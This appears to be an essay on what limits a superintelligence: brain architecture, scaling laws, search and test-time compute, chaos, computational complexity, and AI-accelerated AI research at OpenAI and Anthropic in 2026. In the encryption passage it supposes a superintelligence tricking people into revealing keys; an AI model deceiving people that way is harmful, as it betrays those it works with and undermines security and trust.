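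How a brain is wired may matter more than its size. In *Beyond scaling*, Wack (2026) argues that rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) have four different architectures for sending feedback through the brain, and that growth alone can't turn one into another. In nine of ten mammal species, the density of ion channels, the tiny gates that let neurons fire, follows the same rule. Humans are the exception, with fewer channels than the rule predicts. Wack thinks this saves energy that the brain spends on long-distance connections instead. These connections quickly need more resources as brains get bigger, because their volume grows faster than the brain does. The article doesn't test this theory, but the theory would explain why whales' extra neurons haven't given them more of our kind of intelligence.

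Culture offers another explanation. The essay *Limits to Learning* points out that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes seem to have reached similar limits, though many of them are only distantly related. Drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, it argues that humans got past those limits by learning from one another, and that the amount of available data limits intelligence. On this view, a child can learn what thousands of generations worked out, whereas a chimpanzee has only its own lifetime to learn from.

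The comparison therefore supports only the claim that some combination of a larger brain, different wiring and more to learn from can have enormous effects, and that evolution found one such combination with fairly small changes. We can't infer from it what would happen if someone tripled the size of a human brain and changed nothing else. Digital minds also start with most of human culture in their training data, so they can't gain it again.

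### Why searching harder brings smaller gains

Machines provide better evidence, because people can change one thing at a time. Chess shows why extra computing often helps less than people expect. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. If a program considers b moves at every turn and can examine n positions, it can look ahead

depth in turns = log n / log b

The table compares a program that examines a billion positions with one that examines a million times as many.

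| Moves considered at each turn | Depth with a billion positions | Depth with a million times more |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (every legal move) | 6 turns | 10 turns |
| 6 | 12 turns | 19 turns |
| 2 | 30 turns | 50 turns |

A million times more computing lets the crudest program search about four turns further. The gains are logarithmic, meaning that each equal step forward takes a constant multiple of the computing needed for the one before. Here that multiple is 35 per turn. Knowing which two moves to consider at each turn helps far more. It lets the slower program search 30 turns ahead instead of 6, provided it doesn't discard the best move.

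Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AI in general. They write that just giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess. The breakthroughs came from better ways to search, such as rules of thumb about which options to try and quick estimates of how good a position is. Human experts seem to work this way too. Sotala reports research on firefighters and other professionals which found that novices work laboriously through a comparison of options, while experts usually recognize the situation and know what to do. When experts don't recognize it, they run a mental simulation and use their experience to decide what to include.

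So the best use of extra hardware may be to develop better intuition. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, did this in a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position and suggests promising moves.
2. The program searches ahead from those moves and usually finds something better than the network's first choice.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its first choice is closer to what the search found.
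4. The improved network makes the next search better, and the loop repeats.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) compares Go programs by Elo rating, a scale on which a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search, and its network scored 3,055 when it played its first choice without looking ahead. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 scored 3,144 with search. Training had therefore made the newer network nearly as strong without search as the earlier program was with it.

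In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how playing strength in small versions of the board game Hex grew with computing power. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points until play was close to perfect. It could also replace about a fifteenfold increase in search during play.

Those gains are logarithmic but not small. A 500-point lead means odds of about 18 to 1. "Logarithmic" describes only how the score grows with resources, so whether the return is poor depends on what a point is worth. That is especially hard to say for intelligence, since critics such as Kelly doubt that it has a single scale.

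### What training buys in language models

For language models, the usual measure is loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token of text. DeepMind researchers worked out how best to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data, and then trained a model called Chinchilla according to their results. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling a replication attempt* examines the formula they proposed:

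loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, and both exponents are roughly one third. To halve both terms, a developer needs about 8 times as many parameters and 8 times as many tokens. The computing needed for training grows with the product of the two, so each halving takes about 64 times as much.

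That is close to the increase developers actually used. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much computing as the one before. The essay observes that we would normally expect 70 times the resources to bring a perceptible improvement, and would take the need for such growth as a sign that an approach was failing to scale. Better algorithms reduce the amount of computing needed, but the essay argues that they don't change the shape of the curve relating computing to performance.

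The formula predicts loss, which is only loosely connected to ability. GPT-4 could write working programs and pass professional exams that GPT-3 failed, although the formula describes only another steady fall in loss. The need for more computing also matters less while computing power is growing quickly. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it grows 64-fold in about 22 months. Exponential growth in computing would then bring steady progress for as long as somebody could pay for it.

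### A brain the size of a honeybee's

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, which the researchers judged to be the best use of their computing power. By that standard, the human brain is far too big for the amount it gets to learn from. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses an estimate based on this idea, in which the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.

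A rough version of the calculation shows where such numbers can come from. Suppose each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses is a parameter and each second of life is one example. A 30-year-old has had about 10⁹ examples, or one for every 100,000 synapses. If we keep the product of synapses and examples at 10²³ but insist on 20 examples per synapse, then

N × 20N = 10²³, so N ≈ 7 × 10¹⁰ synapses

This brain would have about 1/1,400 as many synapses as ours and would need 45,000 years of experience. The estimate that Forethought discusses goes further in the same direction, since a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. A digital mind running at a million times human speed could finish a million years of learning in one year, if somebody could supply the experience.

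Tillman doubts the estimate, and several things count against it. The ratio of 20 examples per parameter made sense for one kind of neural network trained on text, but brains may follow a different rule. Nobody knows what counts as one example for a brain. If every second contained a hundred examples, the same calculation would give ten times as many synapses and a tenth of the learning time. Developers have also trained models with about a billion parameters on trillions of tokens, which would take a person tens of thousands of years to read. These models are useful for simple jobs but are much weaker than large ones. A defender of the estimate could reply that an ideal learner would use far better algorithms, but then the conclusion depends on algorithms that nobody has found.

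### What thinking for longer buys

A model can also use more computing after training, by reasoning for longer or making more attempts. According to METR's review of ways to measure AI ability, many studies find roughly logarithmic gains here too. The review cites AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming system, which solved almost no problems at the first attempt, over 15% with a thousand attempts and over 30% with a million. That is about 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts. If that trend continued, solving every problem would take about 10²⁰ attempts.

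METR reports that when no program can check the answers, the usual ways of choosing among many attempts stop helping after several hundred attempts. People seem to make better use of long periods than agents do. On most tasks today, agents do better than people on a small budget, but people keep improving as the budget grows and eventually overtake the agents.

This is starting to change. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving when given far more thinking time than they ever used on a task in training. Extra speed would help such models more than it helped AlphaCode, because it would let them finish those longer chains of reasoning in an acceptable time.

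The comparison between generations of models bears most directly on quality. If a new model were only more efficient, an older one could match it with a larger budget. METR says there is some reason to believe that new models reach scores that would have been almost impossible for an older model on any budget. One study it cites found that the gains between generations came mainly from handling more kinds of task, and handling them more reliably, rather than from efficiency. We would expect this pattern if better training improves thinking in ways that extra time can't. But developers change the data, the algorithms and the amount of computing all at once, so hardware explains only part of the gains.

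### Working memory and new modules

Bostrom suggested that a mind might think better with a larger working memory, since the human limit of about four items seems to restrict what people can grasp as a whole. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which several factors influenced one another. Participants did worse with four factors than with three, and no better than chance with five. If this limit holds human thought back, a mind without it should notice patterns among dozens of factors.

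Current language models seem to be a good test of the simplest version of the prediction, that taking in more at once brings more insight, and so far it has not come true. Some models can take in a million tokens at once, and in the standard design each token can draw on every earlier one, which makes about 500 billion pairs. Yet Genewein and colleagues list very long texts among the things today's models still handle poorly.

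A context window may be a poor match for working memory, however. It makes every fact in it available, but the model still has to connect the related ones. Human experts get around the limits of their working memory by packing more into each item. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four, but the master lost nearly all of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The master was remembering four familiar groups of pieces rather than individual pieces. This suggests that extra working memory would help most in a mind that already had good concepts.

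Bostrom also suggested adding modules for subjects such as engineering. If he is right, a mind with the right module should see answers that others have to calculate. AlphaGo Zero's network fits this well, since it plays Go at a professional level without looking ahead. So does DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences.

But Genewein and colleagues don't count such systems as superintelligent, because each is superhuman in only one area. Both also learned from problems with clear answers, which are rare in business strategy, another of Bostrom's examples. Programming has gone differently from what he or Yudkowsky imagined. General language models became good at it through training on code, without anyone having to design a separate module. Any specialized machinery they have for programming formed inside the same network they use for other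 tasks.

### The proofs of 2026

Most of this evidence concerns tasks that people can already do. Genewein and colleagues describe a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner that AI trained on human work may face an "abstraction barrier" and be unable to form truly new concepts. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. If the barrier is real, a model might be superhuman only in speed and memory.

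Several mathematical results from late 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of this view. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which you color the points of a network. Each line between two points has a rule under which the color at one end determines the color at the other. If every rule can hold at once, the puzzle is easy, because you can guess one color and follow the rules from there. The conjecture is that it is extremely hard to distinguish puzzles where almost all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where almost none can. It follows that for many practical problems, even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are extremely hard to compute.

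Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only recombine what people have written.

On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. The problem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row,

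determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a table with 20 rows, each formula adds up about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut that undergraduates learn computes the determinant with a few thousand multiplications. The determinant's minus signs make this possible, and the new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026) that this was the field's most important result of the year so far. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared the same month. The hypothesis is a claim from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

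These proofs show that AI can have important mathematical ideas that experts missed in decades of searching, but a fast human might have had them too. The agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof wrote about 130 billion tokens. A person speaking at an ordinary pace would need over 5,000 years of full-time work to say as much, which may well be more effort than people have ever put into any one such problem. If the other proofs took a similar amount of work, a lot of ordinary expert thinking might explain them. Moshkovitz's remark is better evidence of the quality of the thinking than the number of solved problems is, although it is one expert's judgment of one proof.

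Mathematics also lets a mind build new concepts from definitions and check them by logic. Lerchner's hypothesis is mainly about forming concepts such as force from raw observations, and a proof about colored networks doesn't test that.

Models do much worse at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

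With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score between 40% and 60%. The drop from August to November and the score below chance may therefore both be noise, but the gap between the models and the human estimate is too large to dismiss as noise. The test measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgment than the experts would also lose points, but nothing suggests that this happened.

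The contrast fits what psychologists have found about human skill. Sotala cites a 1992 survey that lists mathematicians, chess masters and physicists among the professions where experts perform well, and personnel selectors, admissions staff and stock brokers among those where they perform badly. Experts in the first group mostly repeat similar tasks and get quick, clear feedback. Someone who chooses between research proposals may wait years to learn how the chosen one turned out, and never learns what the rejected ones would have achieved.

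AI developers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They can train a model on millions of proofs because a computer can mark each one, but they have no comparable way to mark its research taste. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and warn that AI progress may stall without feedback on general ability that still works above the human level. More hardware would let a developer run more training, but the model would still need reliable feedback to learn from.

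## What faster thinking cannot speed up or predict

A model has to get much of its feedback from the world rather than by thinking. A drug trial takes as long as the patients take to respond, however fast the researchers think. Genewein and colleagues list six fundamental limits on what a superintelligence could do, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five factors that limit how much more a smarter mind could achieve. Some of these limits are permanent, while others only cause delays. A ten-year delay would rule out a sudden transformation, but the same transformation could still happen ten years later.

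### Which limits are permanent

| Limit | On whose list | Ceiling or delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | Both | Ceiling, but often far above anything people have built |
| Speed of the outside world | Both | Delay |
| Building and moving things | Genewein and colleagues | Mostly a delay |
| Missing data | Both | Delay if someone can collect the data, ceiling if nobody can |
| Chaos | Both | Ceiling that better measurements raise slowly |
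| Computational complexity | Genewein and colleagues | Ceiling on exact answers to large problems |
| Logic | Genewein and colleagues | Ceiling |
| Laws, customs and consent | Amodei | Delay, for as long as people insist on it |

Physics sets the clearest limits. Nothing travels faster than light, so an AI on Earth operating a robot on Mars would wait at least six minutes to see the result of each command. Other physical limits are too high to matter much. Under Bremermann's limit, for example, a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits per second, more than 30 orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

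The slow pace of the outside world mostly causes delays. Laboratory mice live for two or three years, so testing whether a drug extends their lives takes about that long. A chip factory takes years to build. Genewein and colleagues add that some arrangements of matter are logically possible but physically impossible to make. This limits what a superintelligent system could ever make, though nobody has a list of what is excluded.

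Missing data can delay what a superintelligent system learns or permanently limit it. Amodei points out that particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. A larger accelerator might supply those results, but no instrument will recover the words of a language whose last speakers died without leaving any record.

The logical limits are permanent, but many particular problems can still be solved. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet in 2024 an online group of mostly amateurs settled the question for all of the roughly 17 trillion of Turing's simple machines that have five internal states.

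Amodei's remaining factor is people, because an AI that respected the law would have to wait for permits, clinical trials and votes. He expects most of the delays to weaken over time, because a clever enough mind could find ways around them, for example by experimenting on cells instead of live animals. He thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if unavoidable waits take up no more than a tenth of the time biology takes today, so Amodei's forecast is also a guess about how many of the waits people could remove.

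Genewein and colleagues admit that we can rarely tell from limits like these whether a particular feat is possible. Their list neither rules out nor establishes that a superintelligence could cure aging, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Chess shows how little a theoretical limit can matter in practice. Perfect play would require searching far more positions than any computer could examine, so no superintelligence will play provably perfect chess, but a phone can already beat every human.

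To show that a task is infeasible in practice, a theorist would have to prove that even good approximations are infeasible. Genewein and colleagues suspect that for many problems nobody can know this in advance. The best way to find out how good an approximate solution could be may be to build one and test it.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Simple arithmetic shows why chaos is so hard to beat. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every T days, then

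useful range of a forecast = T × log₂(largest error we can tolerate / error in the first measurement)

If a forecast's errors double every two days, measurements that are a million times more accurate extend it by about 40 days, because an error takes about 20 doublings to grow a millionfold (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20). Extending it another 40 days would take another millionfold improvement, or a trillionfold in total.

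Jeffrey Heninger applied the same reasoning to pinball in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a 2023 essay for AI Impacts. If each bounce makes an error about five times larger, a player who knew the ball's position to within the width of an atom would lose track of it after 12 bounces:

10⁻¹⁰ meters × 5¹² ≈ 2.4 centimeters

That is nearly the width of the ball. In another essay, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger argues that chaos makes some things impossible for any intelligence to predict, so no intelligence could carry out a plan that depends on predicting them.

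Weather is even harder to predict than the formula suggests. A storm system changes over days, but a single cloud changes in minutes, so an error that affects only one cloud grows much faster than an error in the position of a storm. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this puts a fixed limit on forecasts, however good the measurements. Suppose that halving the size of the smallest feature we can measure buys two extra days, and that each further halving buys 0.63 times as much as the one before, which is the ratio that a standard theory of turbulence gives. Infinitely many halvings would then buy only

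2 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 5.4 days

Meteorologists usually put the limit for everyday weather at around two weeks.

Hurricanes provide a recent test of how close forecasters had come to their limits. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model, published in *Nature* in August, whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. If errors in a storm's path double every two days, gaining a day is equivalent to cutting the initial error by 29%. Michael Lowry found a gain of about that size in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), which reports that the model predicted storms' paths five days ahead up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

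The model gained that day by learning from past weather, without new satellites, so the earlier forecasts were not at the limit of what the observations allowed. Ordinary improvements in weather forecasting have added about a day per decade, so the model's gain equals roughly a decade of them. But a day is small compared with the 40 days in the example above, and the model can't predict where a hurricane will be next year.

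Sotala argues that people may be far from the limits of prediction, and cites political forecasting as evidence. In one long contest, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other volunteers predicted events 100 days ahead. If errors about politics doubled every 30 days, those 200 extra days would require starting information about a hundred times better. The superforecasters had nothing like that advantage. They even outperformed intelligence analysts who could read classified reports, so the other forecasters were probably making poor use of what they knew.

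There may be much less room to improve predictions over decades. Sotala quotes a thought experiment from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what would have happened if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The 20th century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. A superintelligence in 1870 could have known a great deal about European politics, but it would have had no way of knowing which sperm would reach which egg.

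However, a mind that can act doesn't always have to predict. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and hold it before aiming, which stops the errors from growing. If errors double every minute, someone who measures and corrects once a minute never faces an error more than twice the measurement error. Speed helps a lot with this, because a fast mind can correct its course more often if its sensors and motors keep up, even though it can't see much further into a chaotic future. Chaos therefore limits plans that have to work without adjustment, such as a policy meant to produce a particular election result in 50 years, far more than it limits flying a plane through gusty wind.

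### Problems that double in cost

Computational complexity limits calculation much as chaos limits prediction. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities, and each added city doubles the computation needed to find it. A computer that can handle at most 40 cities would handle only 60 with a million times the power, because 2²⁰ is about a million. On problems like this, a superintelligence that relied on better hardware alone would get little further than we do.

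The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that such results are mostly about worst cases and exact answers, and that people seldom need either. In 2006, for example, researchers working on the traveling salesman problem found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. They could do this because real layouts have patterns that the worst cases lack. For a map of 1.9 million towns, the best known route is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one, and no company would pay much to remove that difference.

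Protein folding is another example. In simplified models, finding a protein's most stable shape is as hard as the traveling salesman problem in the worst case, yet AlphaFold predicts most real shapes well. Evolution favored proteins that fold quickly and reliably, so the worst cases rarely turn up in living things. Gwern also notes that complexity limits humans as much as machines. These shared limits don't show that humans and machines are close in ability, just as they don't show that all humans are equally good at planning routes.

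His reply is weakest for problems that someone has deliberately made hard, such as breaking encryption. A modern encryption key can have 128 bits, and a key that is almost correct won't decrypt the data. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and a machine a million times faster would still need 11 million years. An attacker would do better to look for a flaw in the software or trick someone into revealing the key, and a superintelligence might be very good at both.

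The 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture makes approximation look harder as well. One problem it settles is Max-Cut, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. A random division puts half the lines between the groups on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a fast method that averages at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Theorists had already shown that if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. A fast method that did so would therefore give fast methods for a huge range of other problems, including the travelling salesman problem. Almost no theorist expects such methods to exist, though nobody has proved that they don't.

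Genewein and colleagues note that theorists know much less about which problems are hard to approximate well than about which are hard to solve exactly. The proof adds many results about approximation at once. But these results concern guarantees that hold for every possible network, and programs often do much better than 87.8% on the networks people actually have. So the proof weakens Gwern's point about exact answers, but his point about worst cases still stands.

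Even problems proven hard may be less hard than the doubling example suggests. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT, implies that the computing time needed to solve the hardest large puzzles exactly must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations that AI models produced in 2026. If one of them is right, the computing time for this and many related problems can grow more slowly, and a millionfold increase in computing power could handle many more than 20 extra elements.

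### 124 times the tokens, 1.6 times the experiments

AI research should suffer less from delays than most sciences because it happens mostly on computers and needs no patients or mice. If waiting already slows AI research, it probably matters more in almost every other field. Naam argues that big increases in AI activity have so far produced much smaller increases in useful work. By his figures, token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Token use therefore doubled nearly seven times, and each doubling went with only about 7% more experiments.

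Naam cites his earlier essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) for these figures. They seem to come originally from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. OpenAI's text gives neither number, so he may have read them off the charts. The text says that experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in August 2026 since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its supply of computing power had also grown significantly, so even the factor of 1.6 may not be due entirely to agents.

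The factor of 124 is also less impressive than it sounds because it starts from a low base. In January, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of agent activity for every workday of human labor. If we count an agent's hour as equal to a person's, the total work per researcher was then 4.1 times what the researcher could do alone, so it had risen at most about fourfold, however many tokens the agents used.

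A fourfold increase in work could produce only 1.6 times as many experiments for several reasons. Much of the agents' work was technical help or monitoring running experiments, and very little was high-level planning. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time, as Amdahl's law would predict.

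The automation of AI research is uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the models. A project that needs both kinds of work will still have to wait for people to finish the coding.

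Computing power is the other bottleneck that OpenAI names, and an incident in August suggests how scarce it is. New security rules restricted work on the Astra model, and the computing power used for this class of model fell by 59.2% in the following week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity that same week, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments ready to run. When chips are that scarce, agents that think of more experiments mostly add to the number waiting to be run.

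METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that agents have sped up AI research more than Naam's figures might imply. After spending 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR's staff estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

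The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

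Both findings can be true, because they measure different things. Tokens are something a company puts into research, experiments are a step along the way, and better models are the result. Only the number of tokens grew enormously, while 1.6 and 1.9 are quite close together. If agents also helped researchers choose better experiments, so that each one taught them 19% more, then

1.6 × 1.19 ≈ 1.9

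The two figures also come from different companies and cover different periods, so this calculation shows only that they are compatible. Counting experiments ignores their size, and researchers can learn more from one large experiment than from ten small ones. On this reading, Naam is right that each extra token adds very little, but the tokens have still added a lot in total, as METR says.

People still disagree about whether AI progress will keep accelerating. In his September essay, Naam estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He also saw no signs of acceleration at the time. METR's estimate is evidence against his claim about acceleration, but it doesn't refute his claim about feedback, because progress can double in speed once and then stay at that speed. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for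 AI development*, Patel (2026) expects automated research to make so much progress in one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

How much AI speeds up AI research may depend largely on how far METR's result applies to messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI can reliably finish inside companies with the length that test scores imply. At an 80% success rate, the tests imply tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's own records show, and 41 times as long as Google's. If most of the remaining human work in AI research is messy, models could keep improving quickly on tests while the research speeds up much less.

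### Ways around a delay

A fast mind with enough equipment could run trials in parallel. A chemist might want to find the highest of 1,000 temperature settings at which a reaction works. Each test takes 10 days and shows only whether the answer is higher or lower.

| Tests at once | Rounds needed | Total tests | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 days |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 30 days |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 20 days |
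| 999 | 1 | 999 | 10 days |

A chemist in a hurry can finish in a tenth of the time by running a hundred times as many tests. No amount of equipment gets the time below 10 days, but the chemist has to wait only once. This suits digital minds well because they could supervise a thousand tests as easily as one, if somebody supplies a thousand sets of apparatus.

Better ideas also save time because they need fewer and smaller experiments. The number of patients needed in a drug trial is proportional to the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work. If AI designed better drugs, trials would get shorter under the same rules. But a trial to find out whether a drug prevents dementia 20 years later would still take 20 years, unless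 researchers found an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

Simulation can sometimes avoid the wait for an experiment. AlphaFold takes minutes to predict a protein shape that a laboratory might need months to measure. Genewein and colleagues expect simulations to replace many experiments, but not for systems that can't be simulated precisely enough, such as whole organisms, economies or the weather over long periods. Large simulations also take time to run, and someone has to check them against reality before relying on them for anything new.

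AI researchers already use small training runs as a kind of simulation of large ones, which saves time and chips. Forethought's podcast episode with Tillman and Davidson discusses a weakness of this approach, which is that some of the field's most important ideas show their benefit only at large scale. Examples include the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token. A million automated researchers with little compute each might test such an idea, see no benefit and drop it. They could test it at several sizes and extrapolate the trend, but that would work only if the benefit had begun to appear at a size they had enough compute to test.
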